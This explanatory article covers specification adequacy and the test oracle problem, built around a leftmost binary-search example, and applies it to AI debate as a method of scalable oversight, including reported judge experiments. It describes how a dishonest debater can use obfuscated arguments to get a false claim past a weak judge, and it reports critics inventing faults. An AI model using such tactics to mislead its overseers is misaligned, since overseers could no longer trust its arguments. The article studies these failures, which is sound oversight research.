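# Specification adequacy and the test oracle problem in debates about code correctness

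## Background on intended behavior, tests, specifications and debate

Testing and formal verification are the two established ways of checking that a program is correct. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. In formal verification, a tool tries to prove that the program meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do. Either check can mislead if the expected outputs or the specification are wrong. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling which output is right for a given input. Specification adequacy is the question of whether a specification matches what the person who wants the program intended. Both matter for AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue before a judge. When they argue about a program, a machine can settle part of the dispute by running a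 test or checking a proof, but the result is only as reliable as the expected output or specification used.

### The leftmost-search task

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates faulty specifications with a small search task. Given a sorted array of integers and an integer k, the program should return the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or -1 if k does not occur.

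Binary search is the usual fast method for sorted arrays. It inspects the middle of the remaining range, discards the part that cannot contain k, and repeats. Here is an ordinary version:

```
def search(a, k):
    low, high = 0, len(a)
    while low < high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if a[mid] < k:
            low = mid + 1
        elif a[mid] > k:
            high = mid
        else:
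            return mid
    return -1
```

The program stops at whichever match it meets first, and that need not be the leftmost one. On the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] it behaves as follows:

| k | Positions inspected | Returned | Intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 2, 4, 3 | -1 | -1 |
| 30 | 2, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A tester who tries only k = 10, 24 and 30 sees three passes. These tests miss the fault because none of the three values is repeated in the array, and when k occurs only once, any match is the leftmost match. The choice still looks reasonable, since it covers the first value, the last value and a missing value in an array that contains repeats. Even a test with a repeated k can miss the fault. On [10, 20, 20] with k = 20, the program inspects position 1 first and returns it, which happens to be right.

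A proof can also succeed. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, contains essentially this search. Its specification assumes that the array is sorted. A non-negative result must then be a position that holds k, and a negative result must mean that k is not in the array.

The first requirement is easy to prove, because the program returns a non-negative result only after finding that a[mid] equals k. For the second, Dafny uses a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that k does not occur outside the range from low up to, but excluding, high. It holds at the start because the range covers the whole array. If a[mid] is smaller than k, so is everything to its left, since the array is sorted, and the program can safely drop those positions. The same reasoning applies to the positions on the right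 if a[mid] is larger than k. When the loop ends, the range is empty, so k is not in the array. The proof never checks whether k also occurs earlier than the position returned, so it also succeeds for a program that returns 2 when the task requires 1.

The guide is correct here because its stated task is to find a place where the key occurs, and 2 is a valid answer. The same code is defective for the other task.

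Programmers run into this distinction in practice. In *Binary search implementation vs documentation*, a user of the programming language Rust needed a binary search that returned the last match. The standard library's search did this, but its documentation promised only some match. The library also had a test that recorded the actual behavior, with a comment that developers could break it. Rust Magazine's *Optimize Binary Search of Rust* describes a later change, released in May 2021, that made the search faster in the best case. It reports a "surprising connection" between that change and downtime of the Polkadot blockchain network the same month. The documentation for the language Go had a similar gap. In *slices*, the GitHub user markusheukelom (2024) asked Go's developers to document which position its binary search returns when there are several matches.

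### Intended behavior, tests and oracles

The *intended behavior* of a program is the set of input-output pairs that the person who wants the program would accept as right, whether or not anyone has written it down. Mathematically it is a relation $R$, where $(x, y) \in R$ means that $y$ is a right output for input $x$. In the leftmost-search task an input is an array $a$ of length $n$ together with a value $k$. If $a$ is sorted, the pair $((a,k), y)$ belongs to $R$ in exactly two cases:

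- $0 \le y < n$, $a[y] = k$, and $a[j] \ne k$ for every position $j < y$
- $y = -1$, and $k$ occurs nowhere in $a$

Unsorted arrays are not valid inputs, and $R$ contains no pairs for them. A program $p$ is correct if $(x, p(x)) \in R$ for every valid input $x$. The definition uses a relation because some tasks allow several right answers. If the task were to return any match, 1, 2 and 3 would all be right for k = 20. For leftmost search, the example array with k = 20, paired with the output 2, is not in $R$, so this pair is a *counterexample* to the claim that the program is correct.

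A *test* pairs one input $x_i$ with a set $Y_i$ of acceptable outputs, and the program passes if $p(x_i) \in Y_i$. A *test oracle* supplies $Y_i$. An oracle is whatever decides whether the output observed for a given input is right, and it can be a stored answer, a rule, another program or a person. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a partial function, so an oracle may have no verdict on some behavior. They also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. It is used to reason about the errors of real oracles.

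### Specifications, and how they miss

A specification for a single function has a *precondition*, which states which inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the output. A *verifier* tries to prove that a program satisfies the postcondition on every input that meets the precondition. Dafny includes one, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), the advantage of a proof over testing is that it covers all possible inputs rather than finitely many. The Dafny proof above covers every sorted array, including those in which k repeats. Dafny accepts the defective program because the postcondition does not require the leftmost match.

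A postcondition can be even weaker. OpenJML, a Java verifier, has a *binary search* example whose contract requires the result to be a valid position exactly when the value is present, and -1 exactly when it is absent. The contract does not require the position to hold the value. For k = 20 in the example array, the intended behavior allows only the output 1, the Dafny postcondition allows 1, 2 and 3, and the OpenJML contract allows every position from 0 to 4. The extreme case is a *vacuous* specification, which any program satisfies. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, gives the Dafny clause "ensures true" as an example.

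A test suite or specification is *too weak* if it accepts some unintended behavior, as all of these postconditions do when the task is leftmost search. It is *too strong* if it rejects some intended behavior. One of the faulty specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' illustration accepts only positions at which the program has found k, so it rejects -1, the right answer for k = 24. Similarly, if the task is to return any match, a test that accepts only 1 for k = 20 is too strong because it fails a program that correctly returns 2. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the resulting mistakes misses, when a wrong program passes, and false alarms, when a right program fails.

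A specification can be weak even if nobody forgot a clause about the output. In Verus' *Example*, a binary-search page in the official guide, the postcondition again requires only that the returned position hold k. The program does more than this, because it keeps narrowing the range after finding a match. On the example array with k = 20, it returns 1. A reader who sees the program verify and return the leftmost match in every trial could easily conclude that the proof guarantees leftmost matches, but the defective search would also satisfy the postcondition.

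Errors in a precondition have the opposite effect from errors in a postcondition. A precondition that requires a strictly increasing array is too strong, since it rejects the valid example array, yet it lets a wrong program through. Nothing repeats in a strictly increasing array, so any match is the leftmost match, and the defective search satisfies even a postcondition that requires the leftmost position. The proof does not cover the arrays on which the program fails. A precondition that checks only the array's length is too weak, since it admits unsorted arrays. A binary search that works on every sorted array can miss k in an unsorted one, so the verifier will reject a correct program.

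These cases show what has to be true before a proof says anything about the intention. Write $P$ for the precondition and $Q$ for the postcondition. A verifier establishes that $Q(x, p(x))$ holds for every $x$ that satisfies $P$. To get from there to correctness, two further facts are necessary:

- every valid input satisfies $P$
- for every valid input $x$, any output $y$ that satisfies $Q(x, y)$ is a right output for $x$

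The verifier establishes neither of them, because both relate the specification to $R$, which is not an input to the tool. The Dafny guide notes in a parenthesis that the proof shows the code matches its annotations, provided that the annotations are correct. Tests have the same limitation, since the machine compares an output with $Y_i$ but does not check that $Y_i$ matches the intended behavior.

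A standard is *adequate* if it is neither too weak nor too strong for the dispute at hand, so the same standard can be adequate for one dispute and useless for another. For example, the Dafny specification settles a claim that the search returns positions that do not hold k, but it has no bearing on a claim that the search skips earlier matches.

### A warning about "sound" and "complete"

Papers in this area often use "sound" and "complete" for these properties but disagree on which is which. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it rejects everything wrong and complete if it accepts everything right. Barr and colleagues apply the words to test oracles in the same sense. Lahiri's 2024 and 2026 papers reverse the terms, calling a specification sound if it accepts everything right and using completeness for its ability to reject what is wrong. The postcondition "the returned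 position holds k" is therefore unsound for Agarwal and colleagues but sound for Lahiri. The 2024 paper also calls verifiers sound in the usual sense, meaning that they prove only what is true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the words to the debate procedure, which is complete if an honest debater can win with a correct argument and sound if a dishonest one cannot expect to win with a false argument. Calling a specification "too weak" or "too strong" avoids the confusion.

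### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them wins. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, so that a weaker judge could still reach the right verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of this on programming and logic problems. A *proposer* offers a solution and defends it, a *critic* examines it and agrees or objects, and a *judge*, weaker than both, rules on whether the solution is correct. Adding a critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, mostly because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. The judge is the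 weak point in this arrangement, which makes a machine check attractive, since a persuasive argument cannot change the result of a test run. Irving and colleagues had a precedent in Go, where even a novice can tell who won by counting the score, and they describe the Go program AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of the game replace the human judge. For the leftmost-search task, the critic need only name the example array and k = 20. A machine can then run the program and confirm that it returns 2, but it can rule that 2 is wrong only if the standard it checks against requires the leftmost match.

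## How a debate reduces a code dispute to a checkable claim

A claim that a program is correct covers every valid input, which is usually far more than a judge could inspect. The critic can refute it with one valid input on which the program fails, so the debate can quickly narrow from the whole program to that input.

### From the program to a single step

Suppose the proposer defends the defective search as a solution to the leftmost-search task. The critic objects that on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20 it returns 2 and should return 1. This objection combines three claims, and the proposer may deny any of them:

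- the array is sorted, so the input is valid
- the program returns 2
- 2 is not a right output for this input

If the proposer denies that the program returns 2, the critic can ask for a trace, which lists the value of each variable at each step. In the true trace, low starts at 0 and high at 5, so mid is 2, and the program returns 2 because a[2] equals k. A proposer who insists that it returns 1 has to write down a false step, such as mid being 1. The critic points to that step, and the judge only has to work out (0 + 5) // 2 to check it. The claim that mid is 1 is a *leaf claim*, a claim small enough for a judge or a machine to decide directly.

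The proposer may instead accept the trace and maintain that 2 is a valid answer. The trace can't settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the task requires.

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a code dispute that narrows to one checkable claim. One AI system writes a large change to a codebase, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns an incorrect value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing its execution. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, claiming that a library function behaves differently there. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs another version. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the change. This settles the dispute only because the two sides already agree on everything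 else, including which value the function should have returned.

A confirmed counterexample shows that the program is wrong, but rejecting an objection rules out only that one alleged fault. Confidence in a program that survives objections therefore depends on how good the critic is at finding faults.

### What the debaters compute and what the judge checks

Irving and colleagues analyzed debate using computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They showed that a judge with little computing power can rule correctly on problems much harder than it could solve alone by watching two debaters who play perfectly. But the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols that avoid this. The honest debater does little more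 work than it takes to solve the problem, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than either debater.

In a debate about a computation of $T$ steps, debater A writes out a full transcript $y_1, \dots, y_T$, where $y_t$ is the bit written at step $t$ and $y_T$ is the final answer. Debater B names one position where it claims A made a mistake. The judge recomputes that position from the earlier entries it depends on, and rules for A if the result matches A's entry and for B if it doesn't. If A's final answer is false, the transcript must contain a first wrong entry, which B can find by running the computation. If every entry is right, A wins whichever position B names.

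For a computation of $T$ steps, the debaters' work grows as $T \log T$. The judge's time grows only with $\log T$ and the length of a question to an outside source, and the number of such questions doesn't depend on $T$. This version relies on cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot see the rest of the debate, making a false story harder to keep consistent. Without cross-examination, A states what the computation looked like halfway through, B chooses the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

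When the proposer must produce a solution, it also supplies an argument that the solution is correct, and the debate then checks that argument. The guarantee assumes that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. This is a heavy demand for a large code change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their later paper that the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

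### Which leaf claims a machine can settle

In doubly-efficient debate, some steps of the computation consult an *oracle*, which answers a yes-or-no question in one step. This is complexity theory's use of the word, and it is broader than "test oracle". The oracle stands for human judgment together with any other outside feedback, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list search results, sensor readings and the outputs of API calls as examples. The result of a test run or a verifier's verdict would fit the same description. For the search program, the possible leaf claims divide as follows:

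| Question | What can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Is the example array sorted? | A short program |
| Does the search return 2 for k = 20? | A run of the search |
| Does the search satisfy the Dafny specification on every sorted array? | A verifier, if it finds a proof |
| Is 2 a right output for k = 20? | A test or specification that both sides accept, otherwise a person |
| Does the task ask for the leftmost match or for any match? | The person who wants the program |

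Researchers sometimes deliberately have people judge a claim about code without running the code. In the pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a given function produces on a given input, after AI systems had argued for one or both. Running the function would have answered the question, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future in which AI systems understand things that human experts do not. They dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4T and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions.

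People may also disagree about whether an output is acceptable. The 2023 paper adapts the protocol to this case by having debater A state the probability that a human rater would answer yes. If B challenges the figure, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares the share who answer yes with A's figure. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise. The number of questions to raters grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small changes in the raters' probabilities.

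A debate does not correct a mistake that the raters share. If they all take "find k" to mean any match, the defective search will pass the debate after very few questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the original form of debate, a dishonest debater can also split an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can tell which of them is false. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

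Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot feasibly locate the error. Let $x$ be the product of two very large primes. A standard test shows quickly that $x$ is not prime, but no known method finds the factors quickly. The dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to win it would have to name the interval, which requires finding a factor. The same could happen with a program if a critic had good reason to think that a bug existed but could not find an input that triggered it.

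In *prover-estimator debate* the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into $q$ subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks is furthest off and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgment decides. If the judgment is $o$ (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability was $p$, Alice receives

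$$s\,(o - p),$$

where $s$ is 1 if she called the probability too low, -1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. Bob receives the negative of this. If Bob gave 0.9 to a false claim and Alice called that too high, she gains 0.9. If the claim was true and she called 0.9 too low, she gains only 0.1.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice can only guess, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, on which Bob is off by 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument. In general, Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth on average, without much more effort than she uses. But his effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, $q$, so each round can have only a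 few.

Bob can also defeat a correct argument by lowering many probabilities slightly, so the guarantee for an honest Alice requires *stability*, meaning that if the subclaims' probabilities change by less than $\epsilon$, the conclusion's probability must change by less than $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is below 1. Correctness arguments for programs tend to violate this. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all true, and fails if any step fails. If Bob gives each step a probability of 0.96 instead of 1, the conclusion's probability drops to $0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$. That is a drop of about 0.34, while stability with $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows a drop of less than 0.05.

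The proposed remedy is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. For code, the paper suggests broad test coverage, so that the tests are convincing together even if no single one is. But independence is hard to ensure, and the protocol does not check it. The searches for 10, 24 and 30 in the example array look like three pieces of evidence, but none of these values repeats, so all three leave the handling of duplicates untested. A lack of stability would otherwise hurt honest provers without helping dishonest ones, but once voting is added, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

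### Debates about programs before AI judges

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are much simpler than these protocols. The debaters make speeches about the proposed solution, and the judge must give a verdict without running the program. The code problems are 976 competitive-programming tasks from CodeContests+, and the logic problems are 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

The baseline is *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate outperformed consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. This assignment handicaps consultancy because the consultant often has to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues removed the handicap by letting the proposer defend its own answer and the critic choose its side.

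They measured the judges by macro-F1. For one kind of verdict, say "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the wrong programs that the judge called incorrect, $FP$ the right programs that it called incorrect, and $FN$ the wrong programs that it let through. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "correct". The last column below gives the gain from debate in points on a scale of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

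| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Gain over consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (-0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | -0.2 (-3.4 to 3.1) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
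| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

So on programs, debate helped only one pairing out of three. The two null results do not rule out gains of a few points.

In the code pairing where debate improved on consultancy, about 26% of the proposed programs were wrong. The judge endorsed roughly 61% of these wrong programs under consultancy and still endorsed roughly 33% under debate. It rejected correct programs about equally often in both.

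Debate's gain over consultancy depends on the set-up. A simpler judge prompt reduced it from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy and about the same under debate. Using Qwen3.5-122B as the judge too, with the original prompt, reduced the gain to 3.3 points. Both changes together reduced it to 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant. Adding a second consultant that defended its own solution did not close the gap with debate.

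Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% under debate. These figures come from a single AI model, Claude Opus, which rated the transcripts, and its ratings were not compared with those of human raters. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Even the judges that gained may not have checked much, since their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. The team has since said that its judges were probably just rubber-stamping the critic.

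### What a concrete counterexample does

The study does not separate the effect of counterexamples from that of having a critic, but its transcripts show how counterexamples can work. One problem involves building a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or answering "No" if that is impossible. The smallest possible sum is 2n - 1, but the submitted program rejected only sums below n. For three nodes, it answered "Yes" to sums of 3 and 4, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs and a trivial two-node case and approved the program. In the debate, the critic stated the correct minimum. The judge derived it again, traced the program on a three-node input of its own and ruled the program incorrect.

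In another debate, the critic had a valid counterexample and lost. The program should print 1 for n = 0 but prints 4. The critic named this input but incorrectly said that the program prints 0. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the code had a special case for n = 0, and endorsed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Running the program on that input would have corrected both the critic and the judge. It would not have shown that 1 is the right answer, which has to come from the problem statement.

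Critics also invent faults. On the code tasks, they objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the pairing. One critic skipped a line that updates a counter when tracing a program, concluded that the program failed on a sample input, and repeated the trace after the proposer had pointed out the missing line. The sample came with its expected output, so running the program could have settled the whole dispute.

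### Rebuttals

Rebuttals brought no measurable gain. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. When the solutions already existed, leaving out the rebuttals cut model fees for the larger Qwen pairing from about $58 to $21. Rebuttals did not improve macro-F1 for the small Qwen3-4B judge, but they changed 104 of its verdicts from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way, evidently because the proposer's extra speeches persuaded it.

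This result concerns the accuracy of verdicts on fixed solutions. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the effect of using the judge's verdicts to select solutions. The group sampled many solutions to each problem and favored those the judge rated highest, which approximates training but takes less compute. On ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, stronger selection by the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, but on proof tasks in the language Lean, a rebuttal lowered accuracy. The samples are too small to settle much, but rebuttals could still matter in training even if they do not change verdicts on fixed solutions.

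### Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who has also published research on debate, objected to the work by Elasky and colleagues on two grounds. One was that macro-F1 could favor debate automatically, because it gives higher scores to judges that return both verdicts about equally often, and consultancy pushes judges towards "correct". The effect is real. If half the programs are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it says "correct" half the time and about 0.40 when it says "correct" 90% of the time.

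The team replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing. Judges that guessed at random but returned "correct" as often as the real ones would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, so the bias explains about 1 point of the 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on the code problems and by about 11 points in each of the two logic pairings. The two null results remained null. This answers the objection about the metric well, although the gain looks smaller when measured by accuracy.

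Michael also objected that the protocol did not sound like adversarial debate and looked more like "a scaffolded grader". The team agreed that it is not adversarial. The prompts describe the exchange as a collaborative code review that both sides can win, and the critic may agree. The theory of debate is about someone trying to get a wrong program past the judge, and nobody in these experiments is doing that. The results are therefore evidence that a second opinion helps some judges, but little evidence of how judges would cope with a determined liar.

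### Labels that come from tests

All these scores compare the judge's verdict with a label, which for programs comes from hidden tests. If the tests mislabel a program, a judge that is right about it is scored as wrong. Elasky and colleagues chose CodeContests+ partly because its tests are better than those of the older collection it builds on. They abandoned several other datasets, including the programming collections APPS and BigCodeBench, because too many labels were unreliable.

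In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate, which did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They blamed judges for endorsing plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. On BigCodeBench, judges endorsed 90% of the supposedly wrong programs after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the solution. As Elasky and colleagues recount, the February analysis traced this difference to faulty task descriptions and tests. They have since run an automated review of all 1,140 tasks, using debate transcripts as clues, and it flagged 646. The count is approximate because AI models did the flagging, but the review independently found nine of ten problems that users had already reported.

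In one flagged task, the program has to produce a series of dates. According to the description, the series includes both the start and end dates, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten entries, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote programs that return ten. The judge endorsed them, but they failed the test. The team repaired the task by rewording the description to match the test.

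## The test oracle problem, or where the expected answer comes from

A computer can generate a million sorted arrays for the search program in seconds, but this finds no wrong answers unless something decides whether each returned position is right. Barr and colleagues point out that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs did not address this part of the job. The defective search on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] shows why a tester needs both a revealing input and a suitable oracle:

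| Input | Oracle: the position must hold k | Oracle: it must be the leftmost match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 10 | pass | pass |
| k = 20 | pass | fail |

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. Elaine Weyuker later described "non-testable programs", which people write to find answers they do not have. A complicated numerical simulation is typical, since nobody would need it if they already knew the right output. Weyuker argued that testers can seldom get an oracle in practice, and that one may not exist at all, so they rely on partial oracles. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives a simple example. Few people know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312, but anyone can reject 7,000,000 as the answer.

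### A formal account

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, extended an earlier theory of testing that allowed only one oracle and required only that it accept correct programs. An oracle that accepts everything meets that requirement. In their version, an oracle $o$ is one of many possible predicates, and $o(t,p)$ is true if program $p$ passes test $t$. A separate predicate, $\mathrm{corr}_t(t,p,s)$, is true if $p$ really behaves correctly on $t$. Here $s$ plays the role of the intended behavior $R$, not of a written specification. Two properties connect the oracle's verdict with correctness:

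- $\mathrm{corr}_t(t,p,s) \Rightarrow o(t,p)$, which means that the oracle is not too strong
- $o(t,p) \Rightarrow \mathrm{corr}_t(t,p,s)$, which means that the oracle is not too weak

A failing test proves that the program is wrong only if the oracle accepts every correct result. A passing test proves that the program is right on that input only if the oracle rejects every incorrect result. Running the test does not establish that the oracle meets either condition. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although the application does not need more precision. They consider oracles that accept incorrect results very common, because an oracle often examines only some of a program's outputs.

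They also show that the best choice of tests depends on the oracle. In one example, a program should return its previous input, or 0 on the first step, but it mistakenly stores twice each input. The inputs are whole numbers from -49 to 50. If the oracle checks only the output, no one-step test can reveal the fault, because the first output is always 0, but a single random two-step test reveals it with probability 0.99. If the oracle also checks the stored value, running every one-step test always reveals the fault, while a single random two-step test misses it when both inputs are 0.

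### Specified, implicit and human oracles

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from. A *specified* oracle uses a formal statement, such as a postcondition or an assertion (a condition the machine checks at a certain point in a run). It can settle disputes about anything the statement covers, such as whether the returned position holds k. It gives wrong verdicts when the statement is too weak or too strong, or when someone mistranslates an abstract statement into a check on concrete outputs.

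DAISTS, an early system of this kind, compared programs with equations. One of its equations concerns a stack, a list in which "push" adds an item on top and "pop" removes the top item. A push followed by a pop must give back the original stack, unless the stack was full, in which case the push has no effect and the pop removes an older item. Barr and colleagues note that a mismatch reveals a failure "in the implementation or in the axiom". For example, a correct program would fail if the equation left out the exception for full stacks.

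An *implicit* oracle relies on knowledge that applies to nearly all programs, such as that a crash or a memory leak is a fault. Suppose the loop condition in the search program were `low <= high`. A search for 24 in [10] would then crash trying to read position 1, which does not exist. The debaters could agree that this is a fault without agreeing on which match the task requires. But an implicit oracle does not help when a program runs normally and returns 2 instead of 1. It can also raise false alarms, since some programs are supposed to crash under certain conditions.

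A *human* oracle can use expectations that nobody has written down, such as which match the task was meant to specify. But people are slow and expensive, and they misjudge assertions too. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which people evaluated test strings faster and more accurately when the strings resembled real language. In another, researchers paid members of the public to act as oracles. This was feasible, but the participants needed enough documentation to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

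### Oracles derived from other material

When no specification exists, testers can derive an oracle from documentation, past runs or another program. Documentation is more common than formal specifications but often ambiguous. A *pseudo-oracle* is a second, independently written program for the same task. For leftmost search, it could scan the array from the left and stop at the first match. On the example array with k = 20, the scan returns 1 and the defective search returns 2, so at least one of them is wrong under the leftmost reading.

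The comparison fails if both programs contain the same mistake. In the date task that Elasky and colleagues repaired, both debaters wrote programs that returned ten entries, so comparing them could not have revealed the conflict with the test. The comparison can also produce false alarms. If the task allows any match, the two searches return different results for k = 20 although both are right. According to the review *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), someone has to investigate such discrepancies, and the conclusion depends on how reliable the second program is.

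### A metamorphic relation for the search task

A *metamorphic relation* links the outputs of two or more runs of one program. Checking it can reveal a fault even if nobody knows the right output of any run. The idea dates from a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the sine function. Few people can say whether -0.5365 is the right value of sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π - x) for every x, so a program should return the same value for 12 and π - 12, apart from rounding.

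Leftmost search has a relation of this kind too. Let $f(a,k)$ be the program's output, and let $a'$ be the array $a$ with one more number at the end. The new number must be larger than k and at least as large as the last element of $a$. Then

$$f(a', k) = f(a, k).$$

The longer array is still sorted, and the new number comes after every existing element and does not equal k. The leftmost match therefore stays where it was, and if k was missing, it is still missing.

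A tester starts with a *source* test, here the example array with k = 20, and the defective search returns 2. The *follow-up* test adds 40 to the end of the array. The range now has six positions, so the program inspects position 3 first, finds 20 there and returns 3. Because the two outputs differ, the tester can conclude that at least one is wrong, even without knowing that the right answer is 1 both times.

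However, a program that returns the rightmost match satisfies the relation on every sorted array. It returns 3 before and after the 40 is added, and both answers are wrong. A different relation exposes the error, since inserting another 20 next to the existing ones should not move the leftmost match, but it moves the rightmost match from 3 to 4. A program that always returns -1 still satisfies both relations, but one ordinary test on an array that contains k catches it.

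A relation can also be too strong. If the task asks for any match, 2 and 3 are both right, and the relation above rejects a correct program. In a relation Segura and colleagues give for shortest paths, swapping the start and the destination must leave the length unchanged, which is true if all roads run both ways but can fail if some are one-way. A critic who relies on a relation must therefore be ready to defend it as a claim about the task. Barr and colleagues call the automatic discovery of such relations the biggest challenge in this area, since people usually work them out by hand.

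### Regression oracles

A *regression* oracle takes the behavior of an existing version of the program as the standard for later versions. Developers use it to check that a change has not disturbed anything that worked before. Tools can produce such tests automatically by running the program and recording what it returns. For the defective search, a tool could write this:

```
assert search([10, 20, 20, 20, 30], 20) == 2
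```

The test passes today. If someone repairs the program so that it returns 1, the test fails, and it will keep failing until someone either changes the expected value or undoes the repair. The fault has become the standard. EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java, works on the assumption that the current code is correct, as Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) explain in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*

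Tools that infer general properties from runs have a similar weakness. Daikon runs a program on many inputs and keeps the candidate properties that no run has violated. Suppose one candidate is that the result is always the leftmost match or -1. Daikon would keep this property after searches for 10, 24 and 30 in the example array but discard it after a search for 20, even though the task requires the property to hold.

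Regression oracles work well when the intended behavior has not changed and the old version was right. If the requirements change from any match to the leftmost match, some old verdicts become wrong. Barr and colleagues express this as a rule for building the next oracle from the current one, $D_i$. If $\Delta D$ contains the verdicts that the new requirements supply, then

$$D_{i+1}(\alpha) = \begin{cases} \Delta D(\alpha) & \text{if } \Delta D \text{ covers } \alpha \\ D_i(\alpha) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

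where $\alpha$ is an input together with the observed output. Someone still has to supply $\Delta D$. The test in the Rust library avoided the problem with its comment that developers could break it.

### Assertions written by language models

Language models can write assertions without running the program, and they may infer its purpose from its name or documentation. In principle, they could therefore specify the expected behavior even if the code is wrong. But they are usually given the code as well. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 ways of generating oracles with language models, and 75% of them include the program under test in the prompt.

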